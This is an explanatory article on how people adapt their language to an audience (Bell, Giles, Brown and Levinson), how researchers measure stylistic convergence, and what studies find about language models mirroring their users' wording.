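# Do language models adapt their style to their audience, and what follows when they write between people?

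## How people adapt to an audience, and where language models come in

People change their vocabulary, pronunciation, formality and politeness to suit whoever is listening or reading, often without noticing. Linguists call this audience design. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write to people and also on people's behalf. This raises the questions of how far the models adapt in the way people do, and what happens to a message between two people when a model has written or rewritten it.

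Someone who needs more time might write to a friend on the same project, "hey, any chance I can send you my bit Monday instead? this week's been a mess". To make the same request of a manager, they might write, "Would it be possible to move the deadline for the budget section to Monday? I'm sorry for the short notice. The figures from finance only reached me this morning." In the second message, the writer drops "hey", replaces "any chance" with "would it be possible", apologises, and gives a reason that the manager could check. The writer also changes "my bit" to "the budget section", because a manager handling six reports may not know which bit is meant. Some of these changes concern formality, some politeness, and the last one what the reader knows, and researchers have different theories for each.

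### Audience design

The best-known evidence comes from Allan Bell's *Language style as audience design* (1984), which compared two Auckland radio stations that belonged to the same public broadcaster and shared newsreaders. Station YA had a higher-status audience than ZB, a local community station. Bell counted how often four newsreaders softened a "t" between vowels, so that "writer" sounded like "rider", a pronunciation that New Zealanders associate with informality and with Americans. All four did it more on ZB. A newsreader might read the same news in the same studios for both stations on the same day, so Bell attributed the difference to the one thing that had changed, the listeners.

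This is an argument by elimination, so it works only if the other explanations fail. Bell lists this reliance on elimination among eight objections from the sociolinguist Nikolas Coupland in his later textbook, *The Guidebook to Sociolinguistics*, and accepts some of the eight. The main rival explanation came from William Labov, who held that style depends on how much attention speakers pay to their own speech. To counter Labov, Bell reanalysed an older experiment in which a man talked with or without noise in his earphones that kept him from hearing himself, and either facing the interviewer or turned away. On the "th" of words like "thing", turning away lowered his rate of standard pronunciations by 24 points without the noise and by 9 points with it. The noise lowered the rate by 10 points when he faced the interviewer and raised it by 5 when he was turned away. On the "th" of "them",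 however, the noise had the larger effect, 13 points against 4. These results all come from one man, so the argument has to rest mainly on the radio recordings.

On YA, the newsreaders moved towards Received Pronunciation, the prestige accent of England. Most of their listeners did not speak it but regarded it as the right way to read the news, so the newsreaders were not simply imitating them. Bell adds in *Leaving Home* that the broadcaster modelled the language of its prestige network on the BBC's overseas service. Language can suit an audience without resembling how that audience speaks, which matters when judging whether a text fits its reader.

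Bell also sorted listeners by their place in the conversation. The addressee is the person the speaker is talking to. An auditor takes part in the conversation while the speaker addresses someone else, like a colleague copied into an email. An overhearer is outside the conversation, but the speaker knows they are within earshot. Bell expected the effect on style to weaken with each step away from the speaker. In one study he drew on, a Hawaiian creole speaker nicknamed Sailor spoke differently to the researcher who interviewed him than to a friend, shifting 62 per cent towards standard English, averaged over three features. When the researcher merely joined a group of Sailor's friends, the shift was 29 per cent. Bell had only a few such comparisons for auditors, and no measurements of how overhearers affect the fine detail of speech.

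Overhearers can still do a speaker a lot of harm. In 1976 Jimmy Carter, then running for US president, ended an interview with *Playboy* by talking about lust in terms like "screw" and "shack up". Bell thought this language suitable for the interviewer and the magazine's usual readers. But in an election year the overhearers included nearly the whole country, and many found the words unfit for a candidate. Ordinary written messages can have overhearers too, since anyone can forward an email.

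The psychologists Clark and Murphy had already used the phrase "audience design" for something rather different. In *Audience design in meaning and reference* (1982), it meant choosing words according to what the listener knows and has in mind. Speaker and listener rely on common ground, the knowledge that both have and that each can assume the other has. It comes from belonging to the same community, from shared experience, or from what one of them has already said. The friend understands "my bit" because the two of them divided up the report.

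People count on speakers to adapt to what their listeners know. In an experiment that Clark and Murphy describe, a researcher showed Stanford students a photograph of President Ronald Reagan with his much less famous budget director, David Stockman. When the researcher said "You know who this man is, don't you?", students named Reagan. When he asked whether they had any idea at all who this man was, only two of 20 took him to mean Reagan. He said "this man" both times, so the students worked out which man he meant from how confident he seemed that they would know. Adapting in this way depends more on information about the reader than on a feel for style. A writer who doesn't know what the reader knows can get the tone right and still send a message the reader can't follow.

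### Accommodation

Social psychologists arrived at a similar theory, called accommodation theory, which Howard Giles and his colleagues have developed since the early 1970s. It deals with how and why people adjust their language in response to the other person's. They can make their language more like the other person's (convergence), make it less like the other person's (divergence), or carry on as before (maintenance). Giles (2016), in *Accommodative Strategies as Core of the Theory*, gives an example of maintenance from Montreal, where a researcher's helper asked bilingual passers-by for directions in French and nearly half of the English speakers replied in English.

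The standard example of divergence involves Welsh. In *Communication, context, and consequence* (1991), Giles, Coupland and Coupland recount an experiment in which people learning Welsh in a language laboratory answered questions from a very English-sounding speaker. When he called Welsh a "dying language with a dismal future", their Welsh accents broadened and some of them added Welsh words. One woman said nothing for a while and then quietly conjugated a rude verb into her microphone.

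People tend to converge towards the more prestigious way of speaking. Giles and Ogay (2007), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, attribute this partly to the wish for approval, because people like those who resemble them and the person with less power usually has more to gain from being liked. The habit then becomes a norm. People expect a job applicant to shift towards the interviewer's standard speech, and Giles reports that listeners typically rate speakers who keep a nonstandard accent as less intelligent and less friendly than those who converge.

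Prestige depends on which groups are being compared, though. *A new approach to the dynamics of speech*, an early article on the theory, gives the example of New York, where Puerto Ricans took on the dialect of Black New Yorkers far more than the reverse because Black New Yorkers had more power and prestige, even though American society at large ranks their dialect low. There are also exceptions to the rule that people converge upwards. Coupland recorded an assistant in a Cardiff travel agency who, by Bell's calculation, moved on average 55 per cent of the way towards the speech of clients from lower occupational classes than her own. Her shifts towards clients from higher classes were slight and inconsistent. Her job was to win customers, so the search for approval can explain why she converged downwards, but it doesn't explain why she converged so little towards clients from higher classes.

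People can also converge too much. In a 1979 experiment that Giles cites, listeners found a speaker patronising when the speaker matched their pronunciation, speed and content. They preferred a speaker who matched only speed and content.

Speakers also don't always converge towards what they hear. In a study from Thailand that Bell discusses, Thai speakers talked with two people who both spoke standard Thai, one of them ethnically Chinese. The speakers used more Chinese-influenced vowels with that person, which took them further from how the person talked, because they were responding to a belief about the listener. Another person's wording and a belief about that person are separate triggers for adaptation, and someone who responds readily to one may respond badly, or not at all, to the other.

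### Register, variety and politeness

People can adapt both their register and their variety to an audience. A register is the kind of language that goes with a situation, such as casual chat or academic prose. A variety is a form of a language that a community shares, such as African American English or British English. A Glaswegian's text messages differ in register from the same person's grant applications, while they differ in variety from a Texan's text messages. The two are hard to separate in practice because schools and employers tend to expect a standard variety in formal registers. Someone who only wants to make a message more formal may therefore also remove signs of where its writer comes from.

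The usual starting point for studying politeness is the theory that Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson published in 1978. They argued that people want others to like and approve of them, and also want to be free from interference. The theory distinguishes positive from negative politeness, though the labels don't mean good and bad. Positive politeness serves the wish for approval and builds rapport, with jokes, nicknames or shared complaints ("this week's been a mess"). Negative politeness avoids imposing, with indirect questions, apologies and ways to decline ("would it be possible").

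Brown and Levinson also proposed a rough sum for how much care a request needs:

W = D + P + R

W is the weight of the request, D the social distance between the two people, P the hearer's power over the speaker, and R how large an imposition the request is in their culture. Moving a deadline to Monday may be an equal imposition on the friend and the manager, but D and P are higher for the manager, so W is higher too. As W rises, speakers turn from rapport to negative politeness or hinting. These quantities have no agreed units, so the formula is a guide to what matters rather than a way to calculate it. Linguists who work on Japanese, including Sachiko Ide and Yoshiko Matsumoto, have objected that polite forms in that language often mark the speaker's place relative to others and have little to do with avoiding imposition.

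### Where language models come in

A language model can take part in a conversation or act as a go-between for the people in it. The second role is known as AI-mediated communication, which Hancock, Naaman and Levy, in *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020), define as communication between people in which a computational agent works on behalf of one of them by modifying, extending or generating messages. This covers everything from correcting a spelling to writing a whole message. Hancock and colleagues exclude conversations with assistants such as Siri and Alexa, because these do not represent another person. They also ask how much freedom the software has and whether it works for the writer or the reader, since the reader may use software too.

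Sarkar (2026) still uses this definition in *Filter Babel*, and imagines an office worker who receives emails drafted by the senders' assistants. Her own assistant then redrafts every email in the tone she likes best, so nobody can tell what tone the senders intended.

Such a message can involve three roles: the user, who prompts the model; the sender, in whose name the message goes out; and the recipient, who reads it. The user and sender are usually the same person, but when a secretary has a model draft a letter from the boss, the secretary is the user and the boss is the sender.

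Whether a language model adapts to its audience is a different question in each of three situations. In the simplest, the model answers a user, who is also its audience. The model can pick up the user's wording, so researchers can look for convergence by comparing the two sides of the conversation. At the start, a chatbot knows little about an unknown user, much like a shop assistant with a new customer. Bell noticed that shop staff, who deal with each customer only briefly, settle on a house style for the customer they expect. In Labov's study of New York department stores, pronunciation of "r" varied twice as much between stores as it did between employees of different ages or races.

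When a model writes to a recipient for a user, the addressee is absent, and the model may know nothing about that person beyond a phrase like "my manager". The model can see the user's wording but often shouldn't follow it. For example, "ask my boss for til monday, say sorry" should not produce an email in the same style. A model that mirrors its user closely could therefore do worse at this task. The email also has to pass as the sender's own writing, unlike an answer in a chat window. The user reads the draft first and decides whether to send it, so a draft can please the user but go over badly with the recipient.

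The model may also continue text in a community's voice, as when a novelist wants dialogue between Glaswegian teenagers or a researcher supplies the opening of a forum thread. It succeeds if it uses the features of the community's language about as often as its speakers do. The text need not be addressed to anyone, and the task doesn't require tact. A model could do this perfectly and still choose the wrong style when a Glaswegian user asks it about a tax form, since the user may find an answer in Glaswegian patronising. A model can also write a faultless letter to a manager without being able to write two convincing lines in any nonstandard variety.

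To build a chatbot, developers first train a base model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from those before it. A base model will continue half a contract, but it may follow a question with either an answer or a list of further questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers usually start by training the model to imitate example answers to users' requests, written by people or other models. Then they have the model produce several answers to the same request, and people, or a model standing in for them, judge which is better. Developers often train a separate model to predict those judgements and use its predictions as a reward, adjusting the assistant to make high-reward answers more likely. For mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer and supply the reward directly. Each of these stages can influence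 the assistant's style, through the mix of text used to train the base model, the writers of the example answers, and the preferences of the judges.

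## How adaptation is measured

Researchers have to turn style into numbers before they can test whether a model adapts to its audience, or which stage of training changed how much it adapts. *Coordinating Chaos* (Litterer, Jurgens and Card, 2025) reviews 25 ways of doing this for conversations between people. Studies of language models rely on two of them in particular. One measures how similar two texts are, and the other measures how much one person's wording changes the other's reply. Dialect, register and reading difficulty need separate measures.

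### Style matching

The style matching score compares two texts on one quantity at a time, such as their length:

style matching = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

Here a is the quantity in one text and b the same quantity in the other. If a user writes 20 words and the model replies with 30, the difference is 10 and the sum is 50, so the score is 1 − 10/50 = 0.8. Equal lengths score 1. Because the formula divides by the sum, texts of 200 and 300 words also score 0.8.

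Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, applied the score to length and to function words, which are grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "not". They used nine classes: articles, prepositions, conjunctions, auxiliary verbs, common adverbs, personal pronouns, impersonal pronouns, negations and quantifiers such as "many". The word lists come from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a dictionary that sorts words into categories. For each class, a and b are its shares of the words in the two texts. If prepositions make up 8 per cent of the user's words and 12 per cent of the model's, the score is again 0.8.

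Function words are useful for measuring adaptation because people choose them without much thought and can often swap them without changing the meaning. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee (2011), in *Chameleons in imagined conversations*, point out that people adopt each other's use of prepositions even though they can hardly say how many they used in their last sentence. They mention an experiment in which researchers telephoned shops and found that shopkeepers who heard "At what time does your shop close?" were more likely to answer "At five o'clock" than "five o'clock".

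The style matching score stays the same if a and b change places, so it cannot show who adapted to whom. A model that copies a terse user gets the same score as a user who has learned to be terse with a terse model. The score also cannot show that anyone adapted at all. Two solicitors who have never met may write alike because they had the same training. Doyle, Yurovsky and Frank (2016), in *A robust framework for estimating linguistic alignment in Twitter conversations*, raise this objection to a study of speed dating in which couples with similar word use were more likely to form a connection. The study did not control for how similar each couple's language already was, so the similarity it measured may have come from their backgrounds.

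They also imagine a replier who uses a class of words only when the other person has just avoided it. If the other person uses the class in half of their messages, the replier uses it in response to the remaining half. Both use it at the same rate, so the style matching score is 1, even though the replier does the opposite in every reply.

Averaging the nine classes can also hide differences between them. For example, a perfectly cooperative answer to a question about "you" may use "me", and so fail to match on that pronoun. Doyle and colleagues therefore want a separate score for each feature. They cite an experiment on joint decisions in which groups did better when members matched each other's expressions of confidence, and worse when they matched each other's words indiscriminately.

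### The directional score

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee used a score that runs from one person's turn to the other person's reply. For a speaker A, a replier B and a feature t, such as negation, it is:

directional score = P(B uses t given A did) − P(B uses t)

P stands for probability, which researchers estimate by counting. Suppose 40 of 100 user turns contain a negation. The model negates in 30 of its replies to those 40 turns, a rate of 0.75, and in 45 of all 100 replies, a rate of 0.45. The score is 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30, so the model negates more than usual right after the user does. A score of zero would mean that the user's negations made no difference, and a negative score would mean divergence. The replier who always does the opposite scores 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, but got a perfect 1 from style matching.

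*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) computes the score in both directions for WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, scoring the model's replies to users separately from users' replies to the model. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4, both from 2023. Besides function words, the paper scores the 100 most frequent nouns in each collection. Where a suitable database existed, these were limited to nouns with a synonym, so that repeating the user's noun was to some extent a choice.

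An ordinary correlation would also show whether A's and B's usage are related, but it would fall when B used an article after A had said only "What?". Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee thought this unfair, since B has no reason to avoid articles just because A's turn had none. Their score therefore treats only the presence of a feature as a trigger.

A positive score doesn't reveal a motive. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee computed the score for about 220,000 exchanges in film scripts and found convergence on all nine classes of function words. Fictional characters can't want each other's approval, and a scriptwriter who writes both parts can't gain approval from the characters. The writers seem to have reproduced the patterns of normal conversation. A language model that has learned those patterns from its training text could score above zero for the same reason.

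The size of the score is harder to interpret than its sign because, as Doyle and colleagues show, it depends on how often A uses the feature. In the example, the model negates in 15 of its 60 replies to turns without a negation, a rate of 0.25. The score equals the share of turns without a negation times the difference between the two rates, or 0.6 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.30. If users negated in 80 turns out of 100 and the model's two rates stayed the same, the score would be 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, and the model would seem to adapt a third as much.

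They solve this by comparing odds. The model's odds of negating are 3 to 1 after a user's negation and 1 to 3 otherwise, a ratio of nine that stays the same however often users negate. Their statistical model also uses data from other pairs of speakers to improve its estimates for pairs with little data, which helps on Twitter, where many pairs exchange only two messages.

Neither style matching nor the directional score directly measures whether two people grow more alike as they talk. Litterer and colleagues found that only three of 25 measures do. Blevins notes that two people can grow more alike even if the directional score stays level throughout their conversation, because small adjustments at each turn can add up.

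### Variety density and the convergence ratio

Function words say little about dialect. Someone who writes "the budget been canceled" uses the same articles as someone who writes "the budget has been canceled". Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, tried function-word measures on replies from OLMo 2 7B, an open model from 2024, and the scores moved by less than 0.04 between varieties and between training stages. They therefore counted the features that set each variety apart. Their basic measure is variety density:

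density = uses / (uses + missed opportunities)

A missed opportunity is a place where a text uses the standard form but could have used the variety's own. A text with two instances of "ain't" and eight of "isn't" has two uses and eight missed opportunities, so its density on that feature is 2/10 = 0.2. Kou and colleagues calculate the density of a whole variety by adding up the uses and missed opportunities for all its features, then dividing the total uses by the sum of both.

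To measure adaptation, they wrote each request in several varieties and in Standard American English. In one of their examples, a user whose boss has cut the budget asks about theatre tickets for a sister "who keep dragging me to the movies", and ends with "Do y'all have any tips". The standard twin has "keeps" and "you" instead. The model answers both versions, and the convergence ratio compares the gap between its replies with the gap between the requests:

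convergence ratio = (density of replies to the dialect requests − density of replies to the standard twins) / (density of the dialect requests − density of the standard twins)

Suppose the dialect requests have a density of 0.40 and their twins 0.05, while the replies to them have densities of 0.050 and 0.015. The replies differ by 0.035 and the requests by 0.35, so the ratio is 0.10. If a model wrote "y'all" equally often in both sets of replies, the ratio would be zero.

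A ratio of 1 means only that the two gaps are equal, which can happen even when the model matches neither user. Replies with densities of 0.60 and 0.25 would also give 0.35 / 0.35 = 1, though the model would be using more dialect than the dialect speaker, and a good deal of it with a user who had written almost none.

Measuring density also requires enough places where the feature could appear. A short reply may not contain any word that British and American writers spell differently. Kou and colleagues therefore counted uses per 100 words instead for spelling, Singlish and Nigerian Pidgin.

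The accuracy of the counts depends on the programs that detect the features. Kou and colleagues dropped any dialect feature that its detector flagged in more than 2 per cent of replies to standard requests, since most of those detections would be false. They therefore excluded the missing "-s", as in "who keep", which was flagged in up to 59 per cent of such replies, and the missing "is" or "are", as in "she late". As a result, the ratio for African American English is based on features such as "ain't", "y'all" and double negatives, and leaves out two of the variety's best-known features.

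Even the remaining detectors make mistakes when the features are rare. A panel of at least five trained annotators checked 14 detections in ordinary replies and confirmed six. False detections are about as common in replies to the standard versions of the same requests, so they mostly cancel out when the two sets are compared. The detectors for African American English recorded 146 detections in one set of 30,996 replies and 121 in the other. The comparison between the sets is therefore more reliable than any single count. In messages from real users, only three of 18 detections were confirmed, so Kou and colleagues used requests that a program had rewritten into dialect by rule. Nobody rated how natural these requests sounded, and real speakers may use the features more or less often.

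### Biber's features and dimensions

To measure register, many researchers draw on the work of the linguist Douglas Biber, who in 1988 counted 67 grammatical and lexical features in texts from 23 registers. The features include past-tense verbs, second-person pronouns and "private" verbs such as "assume" and "believe". He then used a statistical method called factor analysis to find groups of features that rise and fall together. Past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, for example, are both common in stories and scarce in contracts. Biber treated each group as a dimension of style and named it after what its features usually do in a text.

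Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, list the six dimensions with their opposite ends:

| Dimension | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved | Informational |
| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative |
| 3 | Reference that depends on the situation | Explicit reference |
| 4 | Open persuasion | Neutral exposition |
| 5 | Abstract | Non-abstract |
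| 6 | Elaborated on the spot | Integrated |

A text's score on each dimension is a weighted sum of its feature frequencies, using weights that Biber published. Frequent second-person pronouns, present-tense verbs and short words move a text towards the involved end of dimension 1, where casual conversation falls. These scores are easier to interpret than a list of 67 feature frequencies. A researcher can report that a model's stories have become less narrative, and the reader can check the verbs and pronouns to see why. The dimensions describe English, so for Czech, Milička and colleagues used a separate analysis with 137 features and eight dimensions.

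Dimension scores are usually averages, so a model could match the human average by writing every text in the same middling style. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, avoid this problem by comparing whole collections of texts. They represent each text by its 67 feature frequencies and compute the average similarity between texts within the human collection, within the model's collection, and across the two. Their distance is the sum of the two within-collection averages minus twice the cross-collection average. It is near zero only when the two collections contain about the same mix of texts, so it would detect a model that wrote everything in one style.

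These methods need long texts. Nieth and colleagues found that the features are stable only in texts of at least about 400 tokens, while the request to the manager in the opening example has 29 words. Biber's dimensions work for essays, news reports, or many messages combined, but a single email is too short.

### Readability formulas

Readability formulas estimate the difficulty of a text from a few simple counts. The US Navy sponsored the best known of them, the Flesch-Kincaid grade, in the 1970s:

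grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The Flesch-Kincaid formula gives a text's reading difficulty as a US school grade. "Would it be possible to move the deadline for the budget section to Monday?" has 14 words and 20 syllables, so it scores 0.39 × 14 + 11.8 × 20/14 − 15.59 = 6.7, or almost seventh grade. The version for a friend, "hey, any chance I can send you my bit Monday instead?", has 11 words and 14 syllables and scores 3.7.

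The manager might still find the friend's version harder because of "my bit", but the formula doesn't account for what the reader knows. It also leaves out word order, so the request would get the same grade with its 14 words shuffled. The formula can show that a model uses shorter sentences and words when the user asks for an explanation suitable for a child, but not whether the child would understand it.

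### Baselines and controls

A style matching score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing what two strangers would score. For the simplest baseline, Blevins and colleagues replaced each reply with a turn from a random conversation in the same collection and scored that. If real replies score no higher than the random ones, the similarity comes from the general style of the collection.

*Analysing Cross-Speaker Convergence in Face-to-Face Dialogue* (2024) describes a similar control for whole conversations. In 66 dialogues, pairs of people talked about unfamiliar objects over six rounds. The researchers then formed pseudo-pairs from people who had not talked to each other. The real pairs shared more phrasings than the pseudo-pairs, so talking about the same objects could not explain all of the overlap.

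Comparing a model's reply with that of a person in the same position is a harder test than comparing it with a random reply, which usually has nothing to do with what came before. Blevins and colleagues tested 16 models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, which date from 2024 and 2025. They gave each model at least five turns of an existing conversation and had it write the next one in place of one of the speakers. They then scored the model's reply and the original human reply against the same preceding turn. Over-convergence means that the model scores higher than the person it replaced.

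However, the human baseline depends on which conversations are used. Blevins and colleagues used film scripts, radio interviews and everyday dialogues written by people learning English, none of which are spontaneous talk. In the film scripts, human replies showed more adaptation than random ones on only one of the nine classes of function words, so a model could exceed the human level there without adapting much. The other speaker's later lines also stay unchanged, so that speaker is still answering the person the model replaced and can't adapt to the model.

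Human writing can serve as the baseline for Biber's dimensions. Milička and colleagues gave models the first 500 words of a human text to continue, then compared each continuation with the rest of the original. The human texts also changed style as they went on, moving an average of 1.5 points towards the informational end of dimension 1, so a similar shift in a model's continuation is not unusual. Nieth and colleagues repeatedly split human texts into two samples and measured the distance between them, then checked whether the model's distance from the human texts was larger.

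Content-matched requests are the best control for identifying what causes a change. Kou and colleagues wrote two versions of each request that differ only in dialect, keeping details such as the sister, the tickets and the budget the same. Bell's newsreaders similarly read the same news to different listeners. If the replies to the two versions differ by more than the replies from two runs of the same version, the dialect must be responsible.

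Copying remains a problem even then. A model that starts by restating the question may repeat "who keep dragging" without otherwise writing in dialect. Kou and colleagues therefore ignored quotations and any run of four words that also appeared in the request. Excluding these made little difference, because the models seldom copied that much.

Whether to exclude copying depends on what a study is about. Blevins and colleagues also measured the share of words in a reply that had not appeared in the previous turn, and treated a lower share as more convergence. By that measure repetition is evidence of adaptation, while Kou and colleagues filter out long repetitions as noise. Both choices make sense, because taking up someone's favourite word and using their grammar in new sentences are different ways of adapting to them.

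### Where the measures mislead

Reply length can make people appear to converge in style. In *Understanding Confounding Effects in Linguistic Coordination*, Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014) explain that longer turns tend to get longer replies, and longer texts are more likely to contain any given feature. A study that records only whether a feature is present could therefore appear to show that people imitate each other's use of words whose second letter is "r".

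Gao and colleagues reanalyzed US Supreme Court hearings and discussions between Wikipedia editors, where earlier researchers had found convergence. They measured how much one person's use of a feature helped to predict whether the reply contained it. When they accounted for the length of the reply, this measure fell in the Supreme Court data by a factor of 4.8 for articles and 6.7 for impersonal pronouns. Lawyers had seemed to adapt to judges much more than judges did to lawyers, but most of that difference also disappeared.

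Some of the convergence was real. Gao and colleagues shuffled the replies within each dialogue, which keeps the speakers and the subject the same but breaks the link between a turn and its answer. Lengths matched less closely after the shuffling, so people do adjust the length of their replies from turn to turn. Some style matching also passed both tests in at least one of the collections.

The directional score works poorly for long replies, which chatbots often write. If 98 replies out of 100 contain an article, the score for articles cannot exceed 0.02, however closely the model follows its user. Style matching is less reliable for short replies. In a five-word reply, prepositions can make up 0 or 20 per cent of the words but not 8 per cent. If 8 per cent of the user's words are prepositions, no five-word reply can score above 0.57. Litterer and colleagues cite a test in which length alone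 changed style matching scores by up to 0.15 when the true degree of adaptation was about the same.

Topic is harder to control for. A user who asks about a mortgage will get an answer containing "mortgage", and someone who asks why their printer isn't working will probably get a reply that contains negations too, because it mentions other things that aren't working. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee checked for this by comparing each reply with an earlier turn in the same conversation instead of the one just before it. Convergence fell for every class of function words, sometimes steeply, so the general subject of a conversation couldn't explain all of it. But this check can't separate imitation from the effect of a particular question, such as the one about the printer, because both would be strongest in the next reply.

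Dictionary coverage limits comparisons between languages. Blevins scored conversations in eight languages, but the word lists for Russian, Turkish and Chinese have no articles, and the synonym database doesn't cover Russian or Turkish. An average over function words in Turkish therefore covers different categories of words than an average in English, and a small difference between the two may not reflect how the model behaves.

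All these measures count surface features, so they can miss what a reader would notice. An apology that suits the situation and one that makes it worse may contain the same number of pronouns. Kou and colleagues had hoped to measure formality with a score based on parts of speech, and tested it on 15 pairs of replies in which their panel had judged one reply more formal. The score agreed with the panel on nine pairs, hardly better than chance. A classifier trained on examples of formal and informal writing agreed on 12.

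A language model can judge the texts instead, and can respond to meaning as well as counts. Kou and colleagues gave 40 pairs of replies to their panel and to two open models from 2025, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B. In 15 pairs, the panel thought one reply more formal; gpt-oss-20b chose the same reply in 14 of these and Qwen3-8B in 12. The panel found the other 25 pairs equally formal, but gpt-oss-20b rated only three of the 40 pairs equal and Qwen3-8B none. A study that relied on either model would report differences in formality that human readers don't see.

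Model judges may also favour the kind of prose that models write. This matters most when a study compares a person's own message with a model's rewrite, because the judge may prefer the rewrite for sounding like a model, a quality the recipient could well dislike. Such a study needs human readers, preferably people in a similar position to the recipient.

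## Mirroring the user's wording in conversation

Most studies find that chatbots pick up their users' wording more readily than people pick up each other's. Some studies seem to contradict this, largely because they measure how alike the two sides sound overall, and a model can respond to changes in a user's wording while still sounding quite unlike that user. The models named in these studies came out between 2023 and early 2025, so the findings may not hold for chatbots of late 2026.

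### Continuing other people's conversations

Blevins and colleagues had 16 Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models take over one side of existing film scripts, radio interviews and everyday dialogues. Eight were base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the other eight were their instruction-tuned (post-trained) versions. Testing each model on all three collections gave 48 settings. The table shows the share of settings in which the model's replies were significantly closer to the previous turn than a random turn was, and significantly closer than the human reply was.

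| Measure | Closer than a random turn | Closer than the human reply |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 81.3% | 62.5% |
| Word reuse | 85.4% | 79.2% |
| Proper nouns | 100% | 35.4% |
| Function words (range over nine classes) | 37.5–87.5% | 10.4–56.3% |

These percentages are shares of the settings. In 38 of the 48 settings, or 79.2 per cent, the models reused more of the other speaker's words than the people they replaced had.

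The finding that models match the other speaker's length may not apply to chatbots in ordinary use. Blevins and colleagues limited replies to 40 tokens and told the models to "Continue this conversation based on the given context", whereas a chatbot that answers a user in its own voice often writes several paragraphs. Matching length was also odd in the radio interviews, where a host asks a short question and hopes for a long answer. The models did so more than the real speakers, although they often repeated fewer of the other speaker's words and names.

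Some of the apparent over-convergence on function words isn't adaptation. If neither text contains a quantifier such as "some", style matching counts that as a match. In one dialogue, a customer said "I will take ten." The human reply offered to add "some baby's breath", while the largest Llama base model asked "Do you want them delivered?" The model's reply scored as a closer match only because it had no quantifier. Compared with people, this model underused quantifiers at similar rates whether or not the other speaker had just used one (28.6 and 24.1 per cent).

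Instruction-tuned models generally adapted less than base models, so their adaptation was often closer to the human level and sometimes below it. After a line about medicine on a shelf, the largest Gemma base model replied "Thank you," while its instruction-tuned version replied "Great. And how much is a bottle of 200?" The instruction-tuned version used more conjunctions than the human speaker in 47 per cent of its replies, often using "and" where the speaker had not. The exception was proper nouns. Instruction-tuned models repeated more of these than people did, while base models stayed near the human level.

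The models also distinguished between the two speakers. On most measures, their first reply resembled the earlier turns of the person they were replacing more than it resembled the other speaker's, and the human replies showed the same pattern. So the models weren't simply copying the earlier conversation.

### Sentence structure

Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, examined whether the same models reused grammar from the previous turn in the everyday dialogues. A program divided each sentence into phrases and recorded the grammatical rule for each one, for example that a noun phrase can consist of an article and a noun. Eberstadt then checked which rules from the previous turn reappeared in the reply.

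Replies from all 16 models shared more rules with the real previous turn than with a turn from an unrelated conversation. The instruction-tuned models reused 19 to 26 per cent of the rules, more than the base models (14 to 17 per cent) or the people they replaced. However, their replies also contained more grammatical structure, which increases overlap with any text, including the unrelated turns.

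When Eberstadt adjusted for the number of different rules in the reply, the result reversed, and an instruction-tuned model's odds of reusing a rule were about 40 per cent lower than its base model's. The base models' odds were roughly two to two and a half times those of people. Five of the eight instruction-tuned models still had higher odds than people, but by a smaller margin, and the other three were about level with them. Much of the extra overlap therefore came from replies that used more different rules.

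The topic could also explain some of the overlap, because a reply shares its topic with the real previous turn but not with an unrelated one. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, avoided this problem by giving every conversation the same topic. They created 17 versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, by instructing each to speak in its own way. Each version talked to every other about what makes a day a good day.

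Kandra and colleagues took grammar rules from the second half of each GPT-4o conversation and checked whether the other speaker had used them in the first half. The odds of this were about 22 per cent higher than for a speaker from an unrelated conversation. The same method gave 26 per cent for telephone calls between people, so GPT-4o adapted about as much as people do.

In a second experiment, two of the versions held 506 conversations, and their grammar grew steadily more alike. They may have adapted to each other, or, because both were the same model, they may have drifted back to its usual style as their opening instructions lost influence. The first experiment guards better against drift, which would also make speakers from unrelated conversations more alike.

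### Real conversations with ChatGPT

Blevins came closer to ordinary use with WildChat, where users wanted something from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4) and could react to what it wrote. For comparison, Blevins scored two collections of conversations between people, the everyday dialogues and a set of technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. These are the directional scores for English:

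| Who adapts to whom | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to its users | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| Users to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People in everyday dialogues | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People in Ubuntu support chats | 0.020–0.022 | 0.103–0.104 |

The noun score means that ChatGPT was on average 44 percentage points more likely to use a noun right after the user had used it than in its replies overall. The users' scores are close to those in conversations between people, so users seem to respond to ChatGPT's wording much as they would to another person's.

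ChatGPT adapted more than its users in all eight languages, with a function-word score at least 95 per cent above theirs in each. Its score ranged from 0.048 in Portuguese to 0.135 in Italian. The conversations between people were all in English, so only the English results show that ChatGPT adapted more than people do with each other.

Part of the gap could come from the two roles, since a model has to respond to what the user just asked, while a user can change the subject. The Ubuntu chats count against this explanation, because people asking for help and people giving it had almost identical scores. But the ChatGPT conversations contained about ten times as many words for the same number of turns. The directional score doesn't correct for length, so the true gap may be smaller.

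Among function words, the gap between ChatGPT and users was largest for negation, where ChatGPT scored 0.213 and users scored 0.081. In conversations between people, the score was close to zero. As with the question about the broken printer, this may have more to do with what people ask than with style.

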